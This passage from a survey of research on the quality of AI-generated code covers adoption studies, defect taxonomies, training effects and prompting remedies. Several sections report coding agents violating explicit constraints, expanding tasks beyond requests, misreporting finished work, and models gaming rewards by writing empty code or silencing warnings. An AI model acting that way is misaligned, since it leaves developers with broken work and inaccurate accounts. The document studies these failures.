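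Unmarked AI code also ends up in the comparison group. If an assistant wrote half of the "human" code, the measured gap between the two groups will be about half the real gap. At the company, 36 of the 113 developers whose usage logs showed no AI use had opened at least one pull request with the AI label.

### Two projects and one agent

To estimate what would have happened without the agent, the shop's programmers can look at a similar project that didn't adopt one:

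| Project | Warnings in March | Warnings in September | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop, which adopts an agent | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| A bookshop, which doesn't | 400 | 500 | 25% |

If the shop's warnings had grown by 25% like the bookshop's, there would be 250 in September. There are 300, so the estimated effect of the agent is 50 extra warnings, or 20%. This method is called difference-in-differences because it compares two changes over time. The example compares growth rates because the bookshop's project is twice as large. Subtracting the counts would give 100 − 100, or no effect. Researchers often get the same result as comparing rates by taking logarithms of their data first.

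The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the agent, the shop's warnings would have grown at the same rate as the bookshop's. If the shop also hired two programmers in March, the estimate would wrongly include their warnings in the agent's effect. Researchers can't observe the shop without its agent after March, but they can check whether warnings in the two projects grew at the same rate before then. A close match makes the assumption more plausible, though something else may still have changed in March.

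### After projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025. It uses the file's first commit as the date of adoption. It compares these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file, matched on programming language and on activity over the preceding months, since a growing project may be more likely to try a new tool.

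A statistical model then used the months without Cursor to predict how each adopter would have developed. The effect is the difference between the prediction and what happened, up to August 2025:

| Measure | Average change after adoption | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Unlikely |
| Commits per month | +2.6% | Yes |
| SonarQube warnings | +30.3% | Very unlikely |
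| Code complexity | +41.6% | Very unlikely |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | Yes |

Adopters produced code faster at first, adding three to five times as many lines in the first month, but after the second month the difference was no longer clear. Warnings and complexity stayed higher. Complexity here is SonarQube's estimate of how hard code is to follow. The paper gives its rise as 41.6% in the results but 25% in the discussion section.

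Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, so they also rise as the project grows. A second analysis modelled how size, speed and quality influenced one another from month to month. After accounting for codebase growth, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from having more code, while some of the extra complexity comes from how the code is written.

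The second analysis also suggests that warnings and complexity slow later work, but complexity would have had to at least triple to cancel the gain in speed. He, Miller and colleagues therefore suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. Some of the gain remained in months when developers were still editing the configuration file.

A configuration file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much they used it. Nearly half of the adopters (382) also showed signs of other AI tools, and the comparison projects may have used some too. The results therefore measure the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, with the models available then.

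### Following each issue to the latest version

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced individual problems to the commits that caused them, rather than comparing projects. They collected 302,579 commits that carried the signature of GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They ran static analysers on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files that each commit changed, before and after the change. They attributed a new issue to a commit only if it was on a line that the commit had changed.

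| Type of issue | Number | Share | Most common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | Catching every possible error |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | Using a name that nothing defines |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | Building a file path from unchecked input |

The most common smell looks harmless. An assistant might write the shop's file-reading function like this:

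```python
def load_customers(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as file:
            return json.load(file)
    except:
        return []
```

The bare `except` catches every error. If the file is damaged or missing, the function returns an empty list, so the shop appears to have no customers.

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue, but those that did averaged 17.5 issues each. The share ranged from 7.5% of Copilot's commits to 14.8% of Gemini's. People may use the assistants for different work, so these shares can't be used to rank them.

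The researchers then checked each project's latest version and found that 22.7% of the 464,900 issues they could track were still there. The share was similar for old and new issues, at 22.8% for those introduced more than nine months earlier and 21.3% for those from the last three months. Perhaps developers remove most issues soon or not at all, though the older commits also come from different models and projects.

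The other 77.3% were not all repaired, since an issue also counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the file. The search for commits covered every branch of a project, including any that developers never merged, and issues on those unmerged branches would be missing from the main version. In a manual check of 99 issues, about 85% of the verdicts on whether an issue had survived were right.

The AI commits also removed 439,817 smells, slightly more than they added. That comparison is biased in their favor, because the study counted removed issues anywhere in a file but new issues only on changed lines. Even so, the commits introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed, with about 1.5 new security issues for each one removed.

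Liu, Widyasari and colleagues had no human baseline because they could not be sure that unsigned commits were free of AI, so it is unclear whether 22.7% is high. Surviving issues passed 100,000 by February 2026, but the number of AI commits was also growing fast, so that total doesn't show that the code was getting worse.

### AI code next to older human code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI code with human code. They searched GitHub for comments crediting one of 11 AI tools and worked out which function or file each comment described. A manual check found that they had identified 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files correctly. They then matched the AI code with older code from the same project, written before the project's first known AI commit. This left 36,855 functions and other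 short pieces of AI code, and 7,471 whole files.

AI and human files had about the same number of lines because the researchers chose human code of similar length. The more informative result is that code of equal length from the same project was about equally complex, whoever wrote it. Many structural differences were statistically significant in such a large sample, but nearly all were tiny. The Cursor study found that whole projects became more complex, but the two results are compatible, because crediting ChatGPT for one function is different from handing a project to an agent.

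Duplication differed much more, with duplicated lines making up 27.57% of the human code and 14.29% of the AI code. Nearly all of the gap came from duplication between files. Each piece of AI code had up to two human counterparts, which could resemble each other and so raise the human figure, but human code still had more duplication when the researchers kept only one. The AI code also had more comments and triggered fewer alerts from the security analyser CodeQL, 10.04 per thousand lines compared with 13.56 for the human code.

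The commits containing AI code were smaller than the human ones. Most of the code that Mao and colleagues found is credited to ChatGPT, whose users typically copy in one piece at a time. Commits made with newer tools seem to be larger than human ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for human commits in the same projects, though it sampled only 99 commits.

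In the first week after a commit, AI and human code needed similar amounts of further work. Over 30 and 90 days, AI code went through more changes by more people, and needed a fix slightly more often. A small group of commits accounted for most of this. Mao and colleagues conclude that AI shifts some effort from writing code to maintaining it, but their choice of human code, which they took from periods when the project's size was stable, could produce the same pattern. All code tends to change less in quiet periods.

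### GitClear's figures on copied code

The best-known figures on duplication suggest the opposite. They come from GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. According to its own summary of 211 million changed lines, copied lines rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025. Moved lines, which it treats as a sign that developers are reorganising code for reuse, fell from 25% to less than 10%.

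LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports a newer analysis by GitClear and GitKraken of 623 million changes. Duplication was 81% higher than before AI, and code that hides errors, like the shop's bare `except`, was up 47%.

These trends may be real, but GitClear's data don't show that AI caused them. GitClear compares calendar years, and according to LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), it took its yearly AI adoption figures from Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys rather than from the projects it measured. It has no comparison group like the bookshop, so its results include the effects of anything else that changed in the industry after 2021. The data also mix anonymised private projects with 25 large open-source ones, and outsiders can't check whether the mix stayed the same.

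The share of moved lines can also mislead. Suppose developers move 25 of every 100 lines they change. If an assistant helps them write 150 more lines and they still move 25, the share falls from 25% to 10% without any drop in reorganising. Kadam treats GitClear's work as industry literature with weaker guarantees than research papers. GitClear also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it offers customers the same measurements of their own teams.

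The Cursor study found no clear rise in duplication, but it used SonarQube, which usually reports a copy only when at least ten statements match. Shorter copies, which GitClear counts from five lines, could have multiplied without being reported. The agents in SlopCodeBench nearly doubled their duplicated code, which makes the rise GitClear found plausible for agents that extend their own work.

GitClear can now measure AI use directly through connections to Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It reports that heavy AI users produce 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users and 9 times as much churn, meaning code changed or removed soon after it was written. For the same amount of lasting code, heavy users therefore have between 0.9 and 2.25 times the churn of non-users, so the two groups may hardly differ. GitClear says the gap in output partly reflects who uses AI most. At the company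 that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, early adopters were already far more productive before they started using AI.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

That company's chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. A study by He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

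The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in their colleagues' output over the same months. This attributes a gain of about 1.5 times to AI, though stricter versions of the calculation give a smaller figure. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so this method can't show whether AI caused it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces.

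In the open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the gain had faded within two months. At the company, the gain was larger for people who had used AI more. The company had newer models, no limits on spending and a target to meet, so He, Agarwal and colleagues regard it as close to a best case. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance.

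The extra code didn't lead to more reverts (changes that undo earlier ones), and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Bug fixes followed AI-written pull requests within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than they followed other pull requests. But new features also followed 4.8 points more often, so developers seem to have been busier in general. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found a similar pattern in public projects, where developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones.

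### What a revert rate can and cannot show

Developers revert a change when they notice it is bad and undoing it is easier than repairing it. A steady revert rate is therefore good evidence that AI didn't cause a sudden increase in changes that broke the product. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary bugs and almost none about maintainability.

The shop's version of `remove_duplicates` that loses Cleo works until a second customer without an address signs up, perhaps months later. By then other code may depend on it, and the owner will probably ask for a fix instead of a revert. The clumsy version that copies each record in two places returns the right customers, so nobody has a reason to undo it. Code smells made up 89.3% of the issues that Liu, Widyasari and colleagues traced, and few of them would lead to a revert. Many of the code quality faults that METR's maintainers gave as reasons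 for rejecting patches would also be unlikely to lead to one.

Bugs also have to be found before anyone can revert them, and people at the company were reviewing code less closely. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a similar decline across 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on the others.

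The company study may have missed later fixes because it looked only within 7 and 14 days, while Mao and colleagues found that the extra work on AI code appeared over 30 to 90 days. The company study also counted only fixes by the original author. Developers may also have given AI the safer changes, which would keep the revert rate for AI code low whatever its quality.

He, Agarwal and colleagues didn't run static analysers on the company's code, so they can't rule out that it became more complex, as the Cursor projects did. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers opened about 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, which might point to hidden problems. Without the company's records of reported bugs, the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

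## Tracing defects to their causes

Counts of warnings, reverts and bug fixes show how much repair AI-written code needs, but not what caused the defects, and the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose an assistant returns the version of `remove_duplicates` that loses Cleo. If the owner never said what to do with customers who have no address, adding a sentence to the prompt may be enough. If the owner gave that instruction ten messages ago, a new conversation may help. If the owner gave it in the latest message and the code still doesn't follow it, rewording the request probably won't help much, and the owner needs a test that rejects the code.

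### Eighty-seven types of defect

Tufano and colleagues built a list of defects from three sources in which developers blame an assistant. They searched GitHub for commits from January 2022 to October 2025 with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They found 914 commits but kept only 230 after reading them. Most of the others were false matches, such as fixes for problems that an AI had found rather than caused. They also read 299 ChatGPT conversations that contained code and an apology from the model, and confirmed a mistake in 453 of their 1,863 exchanges. They then interviewed 20 people who use AI to write code.

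The commits yielded 51 types of defect, the conversations added 25 and the interviews 11, for a total of 87. Fifty of these were missing from five earlier classifications, which researchers had mostly built by running models on benchmarks. The types fall into eight groups. Problems with user interfaces make up most of what is missing from this table:

| Group | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
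| Functional correctness | 38.8% | The code assumes that no data is missing |
| Build and compilation errors | about 25% | The code calls a function that doesn't exist |
| Maintainability and readability | 11.8% | The code repeats something the project already has |
| Configuration and infrastructure | 6.1% | The project needs a different version of a library |
| Performance | 4.2% | A tool scans the whole project when it needs a few files |
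| Testing | 4.0% | A test expects the wrong result |
| Documentation | 3.6% | The description doesn't match the code |

These shares depend on where the researchers looked. Wrong algorithms appeared 54 times in conversations but only seven times in commits, probably because developers rarely commit a program whose approach has visibly failed. Maintainability accounts for 11.8% of the cases, but 95% of the interviewees mentioned it, perhaps because developers can tolerate duplicated code for years without blaming Copilot for it in a commit message.

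Some defects have an obvious remedy. In one project, Copilot updated the OpenSSL security library from version 3.5.1 to 3.5.2 and replaced the hash, a long code the project used to verify the download, with an invented one. Copilot could not have worked out the right hash from the surrounding code, so someone had to look it up.

### What developers push back against

Tang and colleagues looked for defects in 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 projects. About a quarter of the sessions come from an early release of SWE-chat, the collection in which users pushed back in nearly half of turns, so the two studies share some of their data.

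GPT-5.4, a language model, read each session as a whole, since a complaint in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. It recorded each breakdown with exact quotations and was supposed to include only those the developer had objected to. When the researchers checked 100 records, they found that some described behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer, or faults by the agent that the log didn't show. They therefore had GPT-5.4 review all the records and reject those without enough evidence, which cut the number from 29,896 to 16,118. Two people then checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine.

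GPT-5.4 also labelled what had gone wrong in each episode and why. An episode can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Main cause reported for these episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Failed to follow a clear instruction (73.68%) |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | The request left something out (44.10%) |
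| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Unclear from the log (48.17%) |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Unclear from the log (49.50%) |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Acted before looking closely enough (41.01%) |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Expanded the task (66.99%) |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | Not reported |

Faulty code appears in fewer than a fifth of the episodes. More often, the agent did something the developer had ruled out. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, but the agent turned it into a full migration. Agents also misreported their work. One developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked, and it replied that all ten parts were complete. The developer then got an error about a missing database column.

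The real share of faulty code is probably higher, because developers can fix a small error by hand without mentioning it. Faulty code appears in 22.89% of episodes with agents built into code editors and 8.49% of episodes with agents that run in a terminal. Violated constraints make up almost half of the terminal episodes.

Conversation logs are better evidence of what failed than of why, so the causes in the table explain less than they seem to. "Failed to follow a clear instruction" is nearly the same as "violated an explicit constraint", and the labelling instructions made it the default when no other cause fitted. It doesn't explain why the agent ignored the instruction. GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause in 26.85% of all episodes. Two people who labelled the same 100 episodes agreed on what had gone wrong in 79% of them, but on the cause in only 65%.

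### Requests that leave something out

Missing information is one of the easier causes to spot in a log, because anyone can read the prompt. In one session, the developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent added infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Infinite scrolling and separate pages can both count as pagination, and the request didn't say which one the developer wanted.

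Such gaps caused 44.10% of the episodes in which an agent misread the developer, and 15.36% of all episodes. Tufano and colleagues found a larger share, tracing 70 of 186 defects with a clear reason to the prompt: 43 to incomplete requirements, 24 to ambiguity and three to wrong instructions. All 20 interviewees admitted that some of their problems came from their own prompts.

A label can show that a request had a gap, but not that filling the gap would have prevented the defect. The experiments by Laban and colleagues, described earlier, are better evidence that filling gaps helps, because models did much better when they received all the requirements at once. The assistant still shares responsibility for many of these defects, since it could have asked, for example, which kind of pagination the developer meant.

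The other 116 defects came from the model. The most common cause, with 28 cases, was that the model got lost in a long conversation. In one case, a developer asked for a `Yield` method that set default values, and the model wrote it correctly. When the developer then asked it to support more data types, the new code no longer had any `Yield` methods. The request wasn't incomplete, because the requirement was already in the conversation. Experiments also support this cause, since models did worse after writing code for earlier requests than after the same number of unrelated turns.

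### Smells in the training data

Few developers object to an unused variable, so session logs are little help in finding where code smells come from. Paul and colleagues attributed the smells in their models' code to the public code that models learn from, because those smells correlated strongly with the ones in human code. But a difficult task can lead both a person and a model to write long, tangled functions, so the correlation would probably exist even if the model had learned from clean code.

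To test the idea, researchers have to change the training data and keep everything else the same. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Clean Code, Better Models* with CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub functions that many models have trained on. SonarQube found 203,180 smells in its roughly 450,000 Python functions, and about two thirds were names that broke conventions. They had a language model rewrite the affected functions, which removed 91.6% of the smells.

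They then fine-tuned three models, meaning that they continued the training of existing models on new examples. Each model had one copy trained on the original functions and another trained on the cleaned ones. All versions wrote functions for the same 1,000 descriptions, which the researchers had kept out of the training data:

| Model | Smells before fine-tuning | After training on original code | After training on cleaned code |
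|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Lite | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

Models trained on cleaned code produced 61% to 83% fewer smells than models trained on the original code. Most of the smells concerned names, but without those the reduction was still 58% to 80%. The models trained on cleaned code were also more accurate at filling in a missing line of code. Their completions passed the tests in 74% to 88% of cases, compared with 66% to 79% for the models trained on the original code.

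Comparing two copies of each model that differed only in their training data gives the strongest evidence for any cause of smells. But the data differed in more than smells. A language model had rewritten much of the cleaned code, so the fine-tuned models may partly have learned that model's style. SonarQube also both selected what to clean and counted the resulting smells, which favours the cleaned version. The cleaning introduced errors too, changing how the code behaved in 8.7% of rewrites across 50 projects with working tests.

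The experiment shows that smells in training data can cause smells in generated code, but not how many of a current assistant's smells have that cause. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on the link between training data and defects and found few that isolated one property of the data in this way. Companies often don't disclose what they trained their models on, which makes it impossible to trace a particular defect to its source.

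Imitation also doesn't easily explain smells that models produce more often than people do. In the comparison by Improta and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder left nearly eight times as many arguments unused as the people who wrote the same functions. Something besides copying human habits must contribute to that, such as the model's tendency to leave out part of the work.

### Rewards that check only the tests

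After a model has learned from existing text and code, its developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the reward often depends on whether the program passes its tests. With such a reward, the shop's clumsy fourth version of `remove_duplicates` would score as high as a tidy one, so training would not discourage its duplicated line.

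Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards like this may explain a change in their data. Between February 2025 and April 2026, pushback became rarer overall, and faulty code made up a smaller share of the episodes, while violated constraints and misreported work made up larger shares. Tests can measure whether code is correct more easily than whether an agent respected the developer's wishes or reported honestly. But because pushback became rarer, the larger shares don't necessarily mean more violations. The rise in misreporting was also no longer statistically clear when the researchers analysed editors and terminals separately, so it may partly reflect the growing use of terminal agents.

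There is better evidence that models learn whatever the reward measures. Kadam recounts a study in which a model rewarded only for code quality learned to write empty code or comments, which contain no flaws to penalise. Kadam himself trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 with a reward for programs that passed their tests and drew no analyser warnings. The trained models' code had about a third fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than the original models' code, with the same number of attempts at each task. The complexity of the code, which he did not reward directly, fell by only about 5%.

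These experiments show that adding quality to the reward changes the code, but neither compared the number of smells before and after training that rewarded only correctness. The explanation's claim that such training makes code worse is therefore plausible but untested.

The same is true of length bias, the suspicion that training favours long answers and so produces verbose code. Kadam describes two ways this could happen. Singhal and colleagues found that when the reward came from a model of human preferences, much of the improvement came from longer responses. Another team found that when the reward came from checkable results such as tests, GRPO, a common training method, artificially lengthened responses, especially wrong ones.

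Kadam points out that neither team studied code quality. A longer response doesn't necessarily contain a longer program, since the extra text may be reasoning or explanation. A comparison he cites found that models' programs were shorter but more complicated than the reference solutions. Length bias could still help explain the bloated programs in SlopCodeBench, but nobody has shown that it does.

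### Generation settings and the Propensity Smelly Score

A model's output also depends on the decoding strategy, the setting that determines how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model assigns. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The same model can therefore produce a code smell under one setting and avoid it under another.

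Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code*, measure this tendency with the Propensity Smelly Score. Pylint marks the tokens that form a smell, and the score is the average probability that the model gives to those tokens, each based on the code before it:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Suppose a line that creates an unused variable has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The score is their average, 0.65. The researchers treat a score of 0.5 or more as a sign that the model is likely to write the smell. This threshold is lenient, because the chance of the model writing all four tokens in a row is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 10%. The later tokens raise the average because they are easy to predict once the model has started the line.

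The score should not depend on trivial details, so the researchers tested it with small changes that kept the code's meaning, such as replacing `a == b` with `b == a`. The score stayed stable for 31 of 41 types of smell.

They then used it to study what makes smells more likely. They collected 500 examples of each smell from popular Python projects, changed one factor at a time, and adjusted for other differences, such as the length of the code:

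| Factor | Comparison | Reported effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No instruction against three increasingly detailed ones | Lower, especially with a list of smells to avoid |
| Architecture | Four models of about the same size | Strong, but different for each smell |
| Model size | Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Small |
| Decoding | Greedy decoding against five other strategies | Mixed, with more stray spaces but fewer of some other smells |

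Only the decoding comparison used newly written code, with CodeLlama completing the second half of each function. For the other three factors, the researchers measured the probability the models assigned to existing smelly code. A larger model is usually better at predicting any code, clean or smelly, so its score can rise even if it writes no more smelly code than a smaller one.

The published numbers also don't fit the conclusion that size matters little. Going from the smallest Qwen model to the largest raised the score by 0.42 for several statements on one line and by 0.31 for unused arguments. The most detailed prompt lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.15 for six of the ten smells listed and by 0.52 for a missing line break at the end of a file, but raised it for the other three. Another reason the effect of architecture is uncertain is that the four models came from different developers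 and had different training data, which could have caused the differences.

In a follow-up, Velasco and colleagues told CodeLlama to avoid particular smells. The median score fell from 0.52 to 0.23 for unused imports and from 0.80 to 0.67 for errors that are too general. This supports the idea that prompts affect smells, but they didn't report how many smells the new code contained. Kadam counted warnings for four newer models and found that a general instruction to write good code didn't reduce the number when each model made only one attempt.

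Users of current assistants can rarely do anything about defects caused by decoding. Kadam, for example, could set the effort level of Claude Opus 5.5 but not how randomly it picked its tokens.

### Working out the cause of one defect

A developer who has the conversation and the code can usually narrow down the cause. The evidence that each of these causes produces defects is uneven:

| What the developer finds | Likely cause | Evidence for the cause | What to try |
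|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt and project files never mention the requirement | Incomplete request | Session logs and experiments | Add the requirement and a test for it |
| Earlier code met the requirement, but the latest version doesn't | Long conversation | Experiments | Restate all the requirements in a new conversation |
| The latest prompt states the requirement clearly | Ignored instruction | Session logs, which don't explain it | Add an automatic check that rejects the code |
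| The code contains a value the model couldn't have known | Missing information | Individual cases | Look the value up and supply it |
| Working code has the same smell in several new conversations | Training data | Experiments on small models | Add an analyser rule or try another model |
| The same smell, but rare in human code | Training rewards | Plausible, but untested for smells | The same |

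The shop's owner can check a guess by sending the original prompt in five new conversations. If Cleo is missing every time, the owner can add a sentence about customers without an address and try five more. If she is now in all five lists, the request was probably the cause. If she was missing from only two of the first five, the request allowed both readings, and which one the model followed was down to chance. The extra sentence is still worth adding, but the owner also needs the test that looks for her name, because one correct answer doesn't show that the next will be correct.

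## Getting better code from the assistant

The shop's owner may be able to bring Cleo back by adding one sentence to the prompt, which takes a minute of typing. Other remedies take more work, because the user has to answer questions, the software has to call the model several times, or a company has to retrain the model. Studies usually compare these remedies with a single attempt from a plain prompt. A method that calls the model five times can look good just because it had five chances, and much of its advantage may disappear when the plain prompt gets five chances too.

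### A fuller first prompt

Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, looked for the details that failing prompts lack. They gave tasks from three Python benchmarks to four models from 2024, ten times each, and kept the 2,369 cases in which a model failed every time. They then gave the model the error messages from the tests and up to five rounds to fix its code, which worked in 986 cases. Finally, the model rewrote the original prompt to try to make it produce correct code on its own. In 690 cases (29% of the 2,369), the new prompt produced a correct program in at least one of ten tries.

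The researchers analysed 627 rewritten prompts by hand. These were the most common additions:

| What the model added | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the algorithm | 57% | The formula for a Jacobsthal number |
| Format of the input and output | 44% | The labels on a plot's axes |
| Examples | 24% | Calls in which one or both lists are empty |
| Conditions the result must meet | 23% | A minus sign before negative binary numbers |
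| Libraries and what to use them for | 19% | `defaultdict`, to count letters |
| Errors to raise | 12% | An error if the data covers more than one year |

Wording mattered less. Firmer language, such as "must" for "should", appeared in 9% of the prompts, and consistent names for variables in 3%.

The 29% probably overstates what a user can achieve, because the models wrote the new prompts after seeing the tests fail. Midolo and colleagues tried to leave out details that only the tests could reveal, but the new prompts still included exact axis labels that nobody could have guessed from the original request. The study also didn't measure whether people get better code by following the guidelines. In a survey of 50 practitioners, many considered examples useful, but only 48% included them in a quarter or more of their prompts.

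Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, measured what each addition does. Their collection, CodePromptEval, has 221 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task has 32 prompts, one for every way of including or omitting five elements:

- two examples of an input and its output
- the function's signature, meaning its name and inputs
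- a list of available packages
- an instruction to think step by step
- a persona, in this case a developer who follows best practices for maintainability

GPT-4o's pass rate ranged from 47.1% with only the step-by-step instruction to 57.5% with the function signature and the examples. The best prompt therefore solved only about one more task in ten than the worst. The signature and the examples helped most, probably because both specify the function's inputs and expected outputs.

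Code quality moved in the opposite direction from correctness. With examples in the prompt, 71% of GPT-4o's working functions lacked a description, compared with 22% when the prompt had the persona, the packages and the step-by-step instruction. The persona slightly lowered both the number of smells and the pass rate. Using all the techniques in one prompt didn't combine their benefits. Part of this trade-off comes from the method, because the researchers counted smells only in working code, and the examples helped models solve harder tasks, whose solutions tend to be messier. Khojah and colleagues think the differences are too large for that to be the whole explanation. All three of their main models date from 2024.

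The easiest way to improve the shop's prompt would be to add one example showing that, given Ana, Ana R., Ben and Cleo, the function should return Ana, Ben and Cleo. If the example makes the assistant leave out the description, the owner can ask for one.

### A question from the assistant

Users often don't know what they have left out, so some assistants ask clarifying questions. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) trained a small model to judge whether a request is clear and a second one to write questions about unclear requests. In their example, a developer submitted a JavaScript function containing only the comment "fetch user data from API". The original model, the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, explained what the function was for but didn't write it. The trained version asked which data to return and what to do if the request failed. The developer answered only the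 first question, and the model then wrote the function.

Students with two to four years of coding experience compared the system's answers with the original model's and preferred the system's for precision in 82% of cases. But the prompts were deliberately vague, and the students rated the answers without testing the code, so the result shows only that questions help when the prompt leaves out something important.

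The hard part is choosing what to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), an earlier system called ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs for one request and bases its questions on differences in how they behave. For the shop, some programs would keep Cleo and others would lose her, so the assistant should ask about customers without an address. But ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* describes a method that keeps only questions whose answers would change the code's behaviour. With the same model, this method asked more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did and scored higher on a measure that penalises unnecessary ones.

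Every question the assistant asks takes the user time to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers 700 software tasks with missing information, reports that too many questions can waste effort without improving the result, because the answers fill the model's input with irrelevant material. Users can limit this by telling the assistant how to ask questions. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the researchers instruct an agent to inspect the existing code first, ask about one decision at a time, suggest options, and avoid a long questionnaire at the start.

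### Asking for good code

The 2024 study of Copilot by Zhang and colleagues is an early sign that specific requests work better than general ones. The researchers selected code with one of 93 known smells and gave Copilot's chat three prompts of increasing detail:

| Prompt | Smells repaired |
|---|---|
| Fix the problem in the selected code | 34.4% |
| Fix the code smell in the selected code | 64.5% |
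| Fix the Long Method code smell (or whichever smell it was) | 87.1% |

The difference between the prompts was greatest for functions with too many inputs. Copilot repaired none of the 22 with the first prompt and 21 with the last. One researcher checked the repairs by hand against Pysmell's thresholds, but the study reports no tests of whether the repaired code still worked. The results also come from a 2023 or 2024 version of Copilot.

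Copilot could fix a named smell because an analyser had already found it. Kadam tested a different request, asking for good code before any exists, in the largest comparison so far of techniques for improving generated code. He first reviewed 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, of ways to make such code more readable, faster or safer. Only 70 measured any of these qualities other than the one the technique was meant to improve. Many techniques also used several times as many model calls as the plain prompt they were compared with.

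He then reran ten techniques on up to four models: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. Each technique had a budget of one, four, eight or sixteen calls per task. The experiments, including some on other models, took 13.69 million requests and cost about $70,000.

With a single call to the model, an instruction to write good code added 4 to 7 maintainability warnings per thousand lines on all four models. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 had 21 warnings per thousand lines and gpt-oss-120b had 29. The programs also became 9–14% longer, but length alone doesn't explain the extra warnings, since the rate per line rose too. Telling the model to plan the program's structure first also increased the number of warnings. Complexity and an automated judge's scores barely changed.

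The benchmark tasks already asked for a quality such as readability, so Kadam's instruction partly repeated that request, and his result is weak evidence about the effect of asking once. A list of concrete faults to avoid may work better than a general instruction. In SlopCodeBench, such a list made the first versions cleaner, but the code then declined at the same rate as without the list.

### Feedback from an analyser

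An analyser loop automates what Zhang and colleagues did by hand. The model writes a program, an analyser lists its faults, and the model uses the list to revise the program. Kadam describes a version by Blyth and colleagues for GPT-4o. Each round, it marks a few of the most serious findings in the code and rejects any revision that does worse on the tests. Over ten rounds, the share of programs with a security warning fell from 45% to 13%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%.

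In Kadam's own experiment, a loop with four calls produced 61–64% fewer maintainability warnings than a single attempt on every model. The other techniques that left the model unchanged reduced them much less.

But a warning can disappear without the code getting better. For example, Pylint warns that `default_name` is unused in the shop's `load_customers`. The right fix is to give that name to customers who have none. Deleting the input is easier and also silences the warning, but it removes the only sign that a requested feature is missing. Kadam cites a study in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the checks of the analyser CodeQL.

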